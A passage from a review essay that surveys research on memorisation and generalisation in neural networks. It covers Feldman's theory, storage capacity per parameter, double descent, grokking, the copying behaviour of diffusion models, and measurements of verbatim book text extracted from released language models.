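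These results show that some memorisation helps, but most memorised images had no noticeable benefit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25 for memorisation, and only about 1,000 of those noticeably helped with any one test image. Feldman's theory allows for this because a learner cannot tell in advance which examples will be useful. The survey *SoK* (2023) also distinguishes useful rare examples from mislabelled ones, and notes that the two look alike during training.

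Some of the benefit also comes from flaws in the datasets. When a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. Such pairs made up less than a fifth of the total, so near-duplicates do not explain the whole result.

*Is Memorization Actually Necessary for Generalization?*, a 2022 conference submission, criticised the method more broadly. It argued that random subsets give a poor estimate of the effect of leaving out a single image. It also argued that removing all the memorised images at once changes the mix of training data, so a drop in accuracy may come from the mismatch with the test set. The second objection is serious for the ImageNet removal test, which took out nearly a third of the data. It is weaker against the CIFAR-100 test, where the researchers removed about 2% of the images and accuracy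 fell almost only on the test images they had identified beforehand.

The submission also reported that more accurate models memorised less, and presented this as evidence that memorising is unnecessary. But Feldman had shown that a model's average memorisation score equals its expected gap between training and test accuracy. If every model fits its training data almost perfectly, those with higher test accuracy must have lower average memorisation scores, whether or not memorising helped them.

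More fundamentally, Feldman and Zhang tested only one family of training methods on fixed datasets. A network that had already learned from many other bird photographs might recognise a white peacock without that one training image. Their experiments show that memorising helped these networks, but the claim that it is necessary depends on the theorem and its conditions.

The value of memorisation also varies with the data. Zhang (2023) reported in a talk, *Quantifying and Understanding Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, that removing memorised images slightly improved accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This complicates some of the evidence that Feldman cited for his theory. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, had lowered accuracy on SVHN from 92.8% to 82.7%. If memorised examples contribute so little there, the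 noise that private training adds probably caused much of the loss.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that, on language tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extended the theory by showing that, in a linear model, memorising rare features separately can let a learner handle a test case that combines them, even if no training example did.

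Memorising can do harm when a network has learned the wrong general pattern. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network could learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows on beaches. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that this brings the training loss to zero, so nothing in training pushes the network to learn what a cow looks like, and it fails on new cows in unusual places.

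### Storing irrelevant detail

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which contain little information. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes problems in which an accurate learner has to store almost everything about many of its examples.

In one of these problems, each example is a string of random bits from one of many groups. Each group fixes the bits at a few positions, and the learner must work out which group a new string belongs to. If it has seen many strings from a group, it can find the positions where they all agree and ignore the rest. With only one string, it cannot tell which positions matter, so it has to keep nearly all the bits. Brown and colleagues proved that any sufficiently accurate model must contain an amount of information about the training data proportional to the number of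 examples times the length of each, although most of the stored bits are irrelevant to the task.

The proof applies to every training method and type of model, but only for problems constructed this way, where many groups have just one example and the learner has no hint about which positions are fixed. Real data usually provide hints. A model trained on many birds can learn that beak shape is likely to matter more than the date stamp in the corner of the photograph, so it could discard the date stamp without much risk. The theorem is also about information stored in the model, which a user may have no practical way to extract.

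### Facts seen once

A learner cannot infer some facts, however much else it knows. Someone who knows a person's name, job and home town still has to guess their birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses such arbitrary facts to estimate how often a model will state falsehoods.

Suppose each statement in a training set gives one person's birthday, and the same birthday may be repeated. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who are mentioned only once. It estimates how likely the next statement is to be about someone new, because if any one statement is removed from the training set, its subject is missing from the rest exactly when that person was mentioned once. If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of further statements would be about people who are not in the training set. The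 same is true in the bird example, where 23.4% of the training photographs are the only ones of their kind and 23.4% of new photographs show a kind that was not in the training set.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the error rate of a base model, one not yet trained further as an assistant, is at least roughly the singleton rate. This bound is close to the singleton rate if there are many possible wrong answers, the training set is large and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once. Its errors come mainly from the birthdays it never saw, and the singleton rate estimates how many there are.

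A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". The researchers argue that many tests discourage this answer by giving it no more credit than a wrong one. Better generalisation would not help with birthdays, because they follow no pattern. Few facts are so arbitrary, though. A surname, for example, may be a clue to a person's native language.

The results of Feldman, Brown and Kalai are all lower bounds on what a learner must store or get wrong. They apply to trained networks as well as idealised learners, provided the data fit the assumptions. One common assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from a single source. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black Box* that the text used to train language models violates this assumption because it mixes many kinds of sources. The bounds therefore explain why a large model would memorise, but they do not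 give a reliable figure for how much.

### Producing valid strings never seen before

At the other end of the proposed spectrum, a learner has to produce something new. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a simplified form of this task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). In their setting, a language is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string is revealed, the learner must output one that has not yet appeared. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language.

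The learner cannot succeed by copying here, because strings the opponent has already revealed do not count, but it does not need to know which language the opponent chose. Suppose the candidates are sets of whole numbers: all numbers from −1 upwards, all numbers from −2 upwards and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. If the lowest number revealed so far is −40, the learner cannot tell whether a lower one will follow, so it can never be certain that it has found the right set. It can still be right every time by outputting a positive number larger than any revealed so far, because every candidate set contains all the positive numbers.

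Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every such list of candidates, whereas results going back to E. Mark Gold in 1967 show that for many lists no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method discards every candidate that is missing a revealed string, then selects each remaining candidate that lies inside all the remaining candidates earlier on the list. From some point on, the true language is among those selected, because the revealed strings have ruled out every earlier candidate that does not contain it. The selected candidates are nested, so a learner that generates from the last one stays within the true language.

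However, the learner may produce only a small part of the language. In the number example, it never outputs a negative number. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for many lists of candidates, no generator in a broad class that includes next-token predictors can both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. The paper also showed that a learner can do both if it receives examples of invalid strings as well.

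Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that, even without that help, a learner can always cover a substantial share of the language while remaining valid. They later proved that the largest share it can guarantee is one half. It cannot guarantee more because the opponent can always reveal the next unused string and so take half of the strings itself.

These proofs establish that a learner can produce valid new strings without having identified the rules of the language, and that producing only valid strings can conflict with covering the whole language. They show only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that training a neural network would find it, and they set no limit on how many examples the learner needs. Validity is also a low standard for creative work, since a generator could satisfy the definition by repeating one safe sentence pattern with a new number each time.

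### One network that learns a rule and stores facts

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a learner that has to generalise and memorise at once. Most training examples get their labels from a simple linear rule. The remaining fraction ε, the facts, get random labels, and the learner does not know which examples these are. A good learner applies the rule correctly to new inputs and recalls the random label of each fact.

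A linear model cannot both learn the rule and memorise the random labels well. If it matches the rule, it gets the random labels wrong about half the time, and if regularisation is weak enough for it to fit more of them, it applies the rule less accurately. Farné and colleagues then studied kernel methods, which predict a label by comparing an input with every training example. In their setting, two numbers determine how a kernel behaves. μ₁ governs how it responds to slight similarities between inputs, and this part learns the rule. μ⋆ governs the extra similarity that an input has with itself. Random inputs with many dimensions are almost unrelated to each other, so this extra part matters only when the input is a training example. It works like the address weights in the house-price example.

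With squared error as the loss, the best amount of regularisation for learning the rule is

λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. When λ is positive, the kernel needs regularisation to learn the rule as well as possible, and this makes it forget some facts. When the expression is negative, the kernel remembers every fact but relies too much on lookup and learns the rule less well. When it is exactly zero, the kernel learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type can and gets every fact right. If 10% of the examples are facts, this happens when μ⋆² is about 0.94 times μ₁². With two rule-following examples per input dimension, the kernel then applies the rule wrongly to 20.84% of new inputs, while the best possible method would be wrong on 20.08%.

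The kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/√n and the lowest possible error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the relative gap between them grows with more data. To halve its error, the kernel needs about four times as many examples, while the best method needs twice as many. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and still store the facts.

The formula applies only to kernels with fixed features, random inputs and very many dimensions, so the team also trained small neural networks on real photographs. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorise random labels for 1,228 photographs of cars, out of 6,144 training images. After training each network, the researchers froze everything except its final layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the amount that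 gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs left many of the car labels wrong. A trained two-layer network did better on both the new cats and dogs and the car labels. A trained four-layer network got every car label right at the setting that gave its best accuracy on new cats and dogs.

With the kernel, a single training procedure produces both memorisation and generalisation, but different parts of the kernel support each, and regularisation shifts the balance between them. This is an example of separate components producing a gradual change in behaviour. The experiment with the four-layer network shows that the trade-off can disappear when a network learns its own features, but the theory does not yet explain how training produces those features.

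## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Researchers have trained the same network many times on datasets of different sizes to study how much it stores and when it starts to rely on general patterns. The theorems about memorising don't answer these questions, because they only describe what a learner must do on certain kinds of data. A network can usually store every example in a small dataset, but when trained on many examples it usually learns patterns that also apply to new cases. The experiments point to different causes for this change.

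### How much a model can store

To estimate capacity, Morris and colleagues made random strings of 64 tokens, picking each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each string contains 704 bits. They trained small language models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these strings and calculated how many bits each model had stored.

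The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose to a ceiling and stayed there. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. The estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from ceilings like this one. The average over the listed models is 3.51, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory, and doubling that to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would store the most.

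At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 0.0054 bits for each token of a trillion-token corpus. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so a model that knows English well may need few extra bits to store each token exactly. If it needed 3 and used its whole capacity this way, it could store 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.18% of the corpus. Larger models face the same limit because they usually train on more text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token.

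But these are averages, and a model can store some texts better than others. "Ozymandias" is about 150 tokens long, so at 3 bits per token it would need 450 bits, less than a ten-millionth of the smaller model's capacity. If the poem appears on a thousand web pages, the model needs to store it only once to lower the loss on all of them. A poem of the same length that appears on one page needs as many bits and brings a thousandth of the benefit. A model can therefore recite many famous texts even though it cannot have stored most of its training data word for word.

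The measured capacity also depends on how researchers train the model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same approach to their own models and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. They do not explain the difference, but several of their settings probably lowered the figure. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling every weight towards zero. Both make arbitrary details harder to retain. Their models had to store only one random label for every four random input tokens, whereas those of Morris and colleagues had to predict whole strings. Song and Ye's models were also much smaller, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and trained for at most about 95,000 steps instead of a million.

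Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage these models achieved, not an upper limit for the design. If large language models stored information at this lower rate, they would have even less room for verbatim text. Neither team measured capacity directly in a model with billions of parameters, so the calculations for larger models are extrapolations.

### What happens when the capacity is full

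Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with text from the web, cut into sequences of 64 tokens, with duplicates removed. On small datasets, the models stored the sequences and predicted new text poorly. Their loss on held-out text began to improve only when the dataset exceeded their capacity, at around 100,000 sequences. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store every text separately has to share information between texts, and that this leads it to generalise.

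Unintended memorisation of each text also fell as the datasets grew, but this is weak evidence for their explanation. A model that has reached its capacity has a fixed number of bits to divide among more texts, so it would memorise less of each one even if the texts were random. The improvement on held-out text is better evidence, because a model cannot achieve it by storing its training texts separately.

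The prefix test gave a similar result. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest sets still completed some training sequences, but they completed almost exactly the same share of sequences they had never seen, so generalisation can account for these successes. The team had removed all duplicates, so this finding does not apply to texts that appear many times in the training data.

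A model can also retain information about a text without being able to recite it. In membership inference, a tester guesses whether a text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues based their guesses on the model's loss on each text and scored them on a scale where 0.5 meant chance and 1 meant perfect. For some models, the guesses scored 0.97 even though the prefix test extracted nothing.

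The guesses got worse as the amount of training data increased. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, they scored 0.96 after training on 19 million examples (about 300 bits of capacity per example) and 0.55 after training on 171 million (about 33 bits per example). So the information that a model keeps about an average text declines gradually as the dataset grows, and the ability to recite the text can disappear well before all information about it does.

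### Double descent in toy networks

The models of Morris and colleagues got worse at predicting new text as the dataset approached their capacity, and then improved. In this pattern, called double descent, the error on held-out examples falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model or dataset grows. The peak tends to come where the model can only just fit its training data. Adding data can therefore temporarily make a model worse.

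Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, built networks small enough to show what changes inside. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, made artificial examples consisting of 10,000 numbers, which they called features. Each feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being active in a given example, so a typical example had about ten active features and zeros everywhere else. The network had to compress the 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the original list:

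h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the example, h is the pair of numbers, x′ is the reconstruction, W and b are the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Since h has only two numbers, the researchers could plot it as a point on a page.

With a small dataset, each training example had its own direction, and together the examples formed a regular polygon around the centre of the plot (a pentagon for five examples). A plot of the features showed no clear pattern. With a large dataset, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the rest. At dataset sizes in between, the plots showed neither pattern clearly, and the loss on held-out examples peaked. In slightly larger networks, longer training raised the peak, while very strong weight decay removed it.

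Henighan and colleagues published their work with a replication by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher. He found the same three stages, but the middle one ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples instead of 700 to 5,000, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also tested two ideas about when the network starts to learn features. The first was that it starts when it can no longer store the examples. Large weights help it keep many examples apart, so stronger weight decay should make it start with less data, but weight decay made no visible difference. The second was that it starts once each feature has appeared often enough, and networks trained on data with rarer or more common features did all start when each feature had appeared roughly ten times.

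This result seems to conflict with the account by Morris and colleagues, in which full capacity triggers generalisation. Full capacity alone cannot be enough, because the models trained on random strings also filled up and had nothing to generalise. Both conditions may matter, since a network can learn a pattern only if it recurs, and a network that lacks space cannot store every example. Jermyn's rule was also less exact in networks that compressed the examples into more than two numbers.

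Finally, he repeated some of the examples within a large dataset. In one run with 30,000 examples, one example appeared five times, and the network stored it in place of one of the five features. When he repeated more than five different examples, the network stored five of them and no features. Repeated examples and general features therefore compete for the same space, and famous poems and grammar might do the same in a language model.

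In this network, a memorised example and a general feature are both directions in the same small space. They differ in how many training examples each helps to reconstruct, which supports the idea that memorisation and generalisation lie on a continuum. But the network has only two internal dimensions and a single task, and the team expected its account of memorisation to be too simple for real models.

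### Grokking and the algorithm behind it

Grokking, the delayed generalisation that Zhang cited as evidence for two modes, comes with longer training on the same dataset. The standard task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the delay in 2022, in small networks trained on part of a modular arithmetic table.

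Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned modular addition and identified the algorithm it used. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrapping. For inputs a and b and a modulus p, it gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

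for several whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, while the terms for a wrong answer partly cancel out. A lookup table for a modulus of 113 would need 12,769 entries, but this method works for every pair of inputs, including those that were not in the training data.

The researchers also followed the algorithm as it developed. According to Song and Ye, it began to form before accuracy on held-out sums improved. Accuracy can jump suddenly even when the model changes gradually, because an answer counts as wrong until the correct option has the highest score.

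In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation for the delay. They described two circuits, meaning parts of the network that each do a particular job. One memorises and is quick to learn. The other generalises and is slower to learn, but it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so once both circuits exist, further training favours the one that generalises. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the generalising circuit does not. The team therefore predicted a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. They confirmed that a network that had learned to generalise could lose the ability when they trained it further on a small dataset.

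### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye expected grokking when a network memorises faster than it generalises. To compare the two speeds, they trained networks of different sizes on modular division and measured how long each size took to reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems. They then measured how long each size took to memorise random labels containing the same number of bits.

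For a modulus of 113, half of the division table gives 6,328 training examples, and their answers would take about 43,300 bits to memorise. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store them. Some networks above this size still generalised without delay, and only larger ones showed grokking, so the capacity to memorise the training data does not by itself determine when grokking begins.

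The researchers explain this by the speed at which large networks memorise. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise random labels was roughly

12.07 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. A network that had to fill 40% of its capacity needed about 1,000 passes, while one large enough for the same labels to fill only 10% needed about 37. Larger networks also generalised in fewer passes, but the improvement was less steep. Beyond a certain size, memorising therefore came first and generalising came later.

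Across ten moduli between 97 and 139, the network size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking became consistent (rank correlation 0.988), though the observed sizes were typically about 32% below the predicted ones. The fitted curves also predicted that, for moduli above about 168, the dataset would be too large for a network of any size to grok consistently. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes tested grokked in all ten runs, but five cases of consistent grokking occurred at moduli between 173 and 191. Even at 199, 30 of the 190 runs showed some delay.

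Grokking gives some support to the view that memorisation and generalisation are two mechanisms. In modular addition, researchers have found an algorithm that works quite differently from a lookup table, and the theory of competing circuits correctly predicted new behaviour. The race between two speeds is also consistent with this view, but Song and Ye assumed two processes from the start and measured them on separate datasets. They acknowledge that a network may do some memorising while it learns to generalise, so their measurements do not show that the processes are independent.

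How sharply the stages separate also depends on the conditions. Small networks generalised without first memorising everything, and Song and Ye cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which networks partly generalised before they finished memorising. The evidence is therefore consistent with two mechanisms operating together in varying proportions.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

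A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing noise step by step. In training, a program adds a known amount of noise to a training image and the network learns to predict that noise, which is equivalent to estimating the original. The loss is the squared error, so the best estimate is an average of all the possible originals, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy image. If the training set is the only source of originals, the weight of training image yᵢ for a noisy image x is proportional to

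exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / (2s²))

where ‖x − yᵢ‖ is the distance between the two images and s² is the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose that each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only 0 and 10. The current noisy value is 4. If the noise has a variance of 25, either original is plausible, and the best estimate is about 4.0. If the variance is 1, the value almost certainly came from 0, and the best estimate is about 0.0005. As the noise decreases, the nearest training example dominates the estimate, and the process ends at that example. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) concludes more generally that a network that learned its finite training set perfectly would return only training images.

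A diffusion model can therefore create new images only if it falls short of the lowest possible training loss. The network might be too small, training might stop too early, or the network's design might favour smoother solutions. Its output then depends on how it falls short, since many imperfect networks would produce only noise or blur.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compared two diffusion models trained on separate halves of an image collection. The models memorised their images when the training sets were small, but with large sets they learned essentially the same probabilities for images. If each model had copied its own half, their probabilities would have differed.

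The agreement shows that the networks did not depend on particular images, but both could have been wrong in the same way. According to the paper, these networks tend to separate pictures from noise using wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in an image. This works well for many images, but on simple pictures of discs that varied in position, size and brightness, it left some noise in place and the networks performed below the best possible level.

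### From copied images to new ones

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied what happens between copying and generalising by comparing diffusion models with associative memories, networks that store patterns as low points in a landscape. Given a damaged pattern, an associative memory moves downhill until it reaches a stored one. If it has to store too many patterns, new low points appear that match none of them. Researchers had long treated these low points, called spurious states, as errors. The team predicted that diffusion models would have them too.

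To test this, they trained models on four image collections, using 38 dataset sizes for each, from two images up to the full collection. Every model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. Pham gives the rules for sorting the results:

| Type of generated image | Close match in the training set | Close match among the other generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Usually |
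| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

Models produced mainly memorised images when the training set was small and mainly generalised images when it was large. Spurious images were most common around the transition, at 4,896 training images for a collection of churches, 7,724 for pictures of clothing and slightly below 21,379 for handwritten digits. One model trained on the clothing repeatedly produced the same shirt with one sleeve, though the training shirts had either two sleeves or none. Wider networks, which have more parameters, needed larger training sets before they generalised, as expected if they can store more images.

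Pham also added noise to generated images and checked whether the model returned to the same image. Memorised images withstood the most noise, spurious ones less, and generalised ones almost none. This supports the idea that the three types occupy different parts of the model's landscape. A second test measured how sharply the landscape curves around each image. It separated the types less well, and hardly at all for CIFAR-10.

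The boundaries between the types depend partly on the researchers' choices. They set the cut-off for a close match by inspecting the distances between images. When they generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, rather than four times as many, they found more spurious images near the peak because more of the images had a match. The model would therefore probably have eventually repeated some of the images that they had counted as generalised. Pham claims that spurious states appear as generalisation begins, not that they cause it.

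The same change occurs in diffusion models that generate text. Pham replaced some tokens in a sentence with random ones and tested whether the model restored the originals. Models trained on little data restored their training sentences perfectly and failed on new ones. As the dataset grew, they became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring new ones, until they did both equally well. The largest of the three models, with about 384 million parameters, needed more data than the smaller ones to reach this point.

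Whether a model memorises depends on how long it is trained as well as on the amount of data. Pham describes work by Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), who identified two timescales in diffusion models. The time a model needs to generate good images does not depend on the size of the dataset, but the time before it starts to memorise grows in proportion to it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model needs 5,000 steps to produce good images and starts to memorise 1,000 training images after 10,000 steps. With 10,000 training images, it would start to memorise only after 100,000 steps. A larger dataset therefore leaves more time to stop training after the model can produce good new images and before it starts to memorise.

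This is the reverse of grokking, where memorisation comes first, so neither order is a general feature of learning. Both orders fit the idea that memorisation and generalisation develop in parallel, and that which one finishes first depends on the size of the network, the dataset and the task.

### Learning curves from a pure memoriser

Some researchers have also used the order of learning to work out what a language model has learned. Jian and Manning (2026) tracked how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned groups of English verbs, such as verbs of giving ("give", "sell") and verbs of motion ("go", "walk"). The model's predictions began to differ between these two groups about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs in the same group. They concluded that the model learned the abstract classes first. As a check, they built a simple program that counted which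 words followed each verb, and it showed the opposite order.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no abstract classes can produce either order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate record for every verb. It estimates the probability that a word t follows a verb as

(count of t after the verb + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words observed after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary and k controls how cautious the learner is. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a single observation raises the estimate for that word to about 50% if k is 0.001, but only to about 0.2% if k is 1.

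In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, verbs in the same group shared some typical following words, and each verb also had some of its own. They applied Jian and Manning's tests. When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in over 98% of the simulations. When k was 1, differences between the groups appeared first in 70% and differences between individual verbs in 17%. The learner worked the same way in both cases and never used what it learned about one verb to learn about another.

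A learner passes the test for groups if its predictions for a verb are closer to those for the verb's own group than to those for the other group, however small the differences are. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the differences reach a fixed size. A cautious learner's predictions all change slowly, so it can pass the first test while every difference is still too small for the second.

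Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that the order of these two events cannot show whether GPT-2 learns without abstraction. They suggest that language models behave like cautious learners because the models combine what they observe about a word with averages over similar words. But this links one verb to another, which the simulated learner cannot do. Their simulations therefore show that Jian and Manning's test is inadequate, but not that GPT-2 works like the simulated learner.

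They also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated. To learn which words follow "give", a model has to learn many of the things that distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion, so its knowledge of the verb already includes knowledge of the group. This favours a continuum, but it is an argument about how networks represent words, not a result of the simulations. The simulated "pure memoriser" also generalises from one sentence to another, since it can make reasonable predictions about a new sentence if it contains a familiar verb.

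The criticism weakens any argument that relies only on which of two curves rises first, but most of the evidence from grokking doesn't rely on that alone. With a modulus of 113, a network that stored every sum separately would get only one in 113 unseen sums right. Nanda and colleagues also found the algorithm by examining the network. The exact training-set size at which grokking begins is less certain, because Song and Ye defined the delay as the time between training accuracy reaching 99% and held-out accuracy reaching 98%.

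For diffusion models, the lack of a close match to a training image is weak evidence of generalisation. A program that stored every training image and output random blends of them would produce many pictures that counted as generalised under Pham's rules. Blending is a harder way to explain agreement between networks trained on separate halves of the data, because two such programs would blend different images and we would not expect their outputs to match.

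## Text that released models repeat word for word

A large model can store only a small part of its training text exactly, and it should be most likely to store texts that appear many times. Researchers have tested this by prompting released models with the beginnings of passages from their training data. On average the models complete few of these passages word for word, but they can reproduce a handful of books almost in full. Models can also complete some passages because the wording is predictable, so an exact match does not always mean that a model stored the words.

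### Size, repetition and prompt length

An early study of GPT-2 identified only about 600 memorised examples in 40 gigabytes of training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with passages from their training data and reached a much higher estimate. They found that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, the text collection it was trained on.

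They then measured what affects memorisation, using a sample in which heavily repeated passages were far more common than in the Pile as a whole. In this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that a model could complete by 19 percentage points, or nearly six points per doubling. The share also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and it rose with longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

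Larger models predict all text better, so they might complete more passages without having memorised more. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than smaller ones. The larger models trained on the Pile therefore completed more passages mainly because they had memorised more.

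These percentages are averages over many unrelated passages. Later work has tested much larger models on individual books, and the results vary far more.

### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of a given book a given model has memorised. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the 200 at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

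For each book, a program took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. The researchers applied the probabilistic prefix test of Hayes and colleagues, using the first 50 tokens of each passage as the prompt. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing exactly the next 50. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% each on average. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the second half of at least one extracted passage.

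The team ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training, to find out whether chance or good guessing could produce such matches. Only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted as extracted. In one of these books, a novel, every other passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, gave a similar result on an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only extractable parts were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

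Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the 200 books tested. Yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares coverage, the share of a book memorised, for the Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. In each successive column, the model must be more likely to reproduce a passage for it to count as memorised.

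| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

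Larger models generally memorised more, but not for every book. In the strictest column, Pythia 12B covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, although both amounts are tiny. Model family also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered 3.9% and 5.8%. Some of that gap could be because the other developers did not train on the whole book. But Cooper and colleagues also found differences on *Harry Potter*, which the evidence strongly suggests was in the training data of all these models.

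Newer Llama models usually memorised more of a given book than older ones of about the same size, even though Meta trained the newer ones on more text. A larger training set leaves less capacity per token, so the increase probably reflects extra copies of certain books or other choices Meta made in training. Repetition explains some of the memorisation. The seven largest models, from several developers, had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that many web pages quote.

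A model may have memorised more of a low-coverage book than the standard prompt reveals. When the researchers lengthened the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The model did not reproduce other passages at any prompt length they tried, so longer prompts are not enough to make a model produce any given text.

The test supplies 50 correct tokens for every passage, so coverage also does not mean that a model can write out a book in one go. With *Harry Potter*, however, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial chat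 models could also return most of a famous novel, though most of its experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

### Copied text in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models from four developers 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel post, a film review or a tutorial. The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched for matches in ten terabytes of web text. They counted any string of at least 50 characters in the models' responses that exactly matched the web text, excluding text that the user had supplied.

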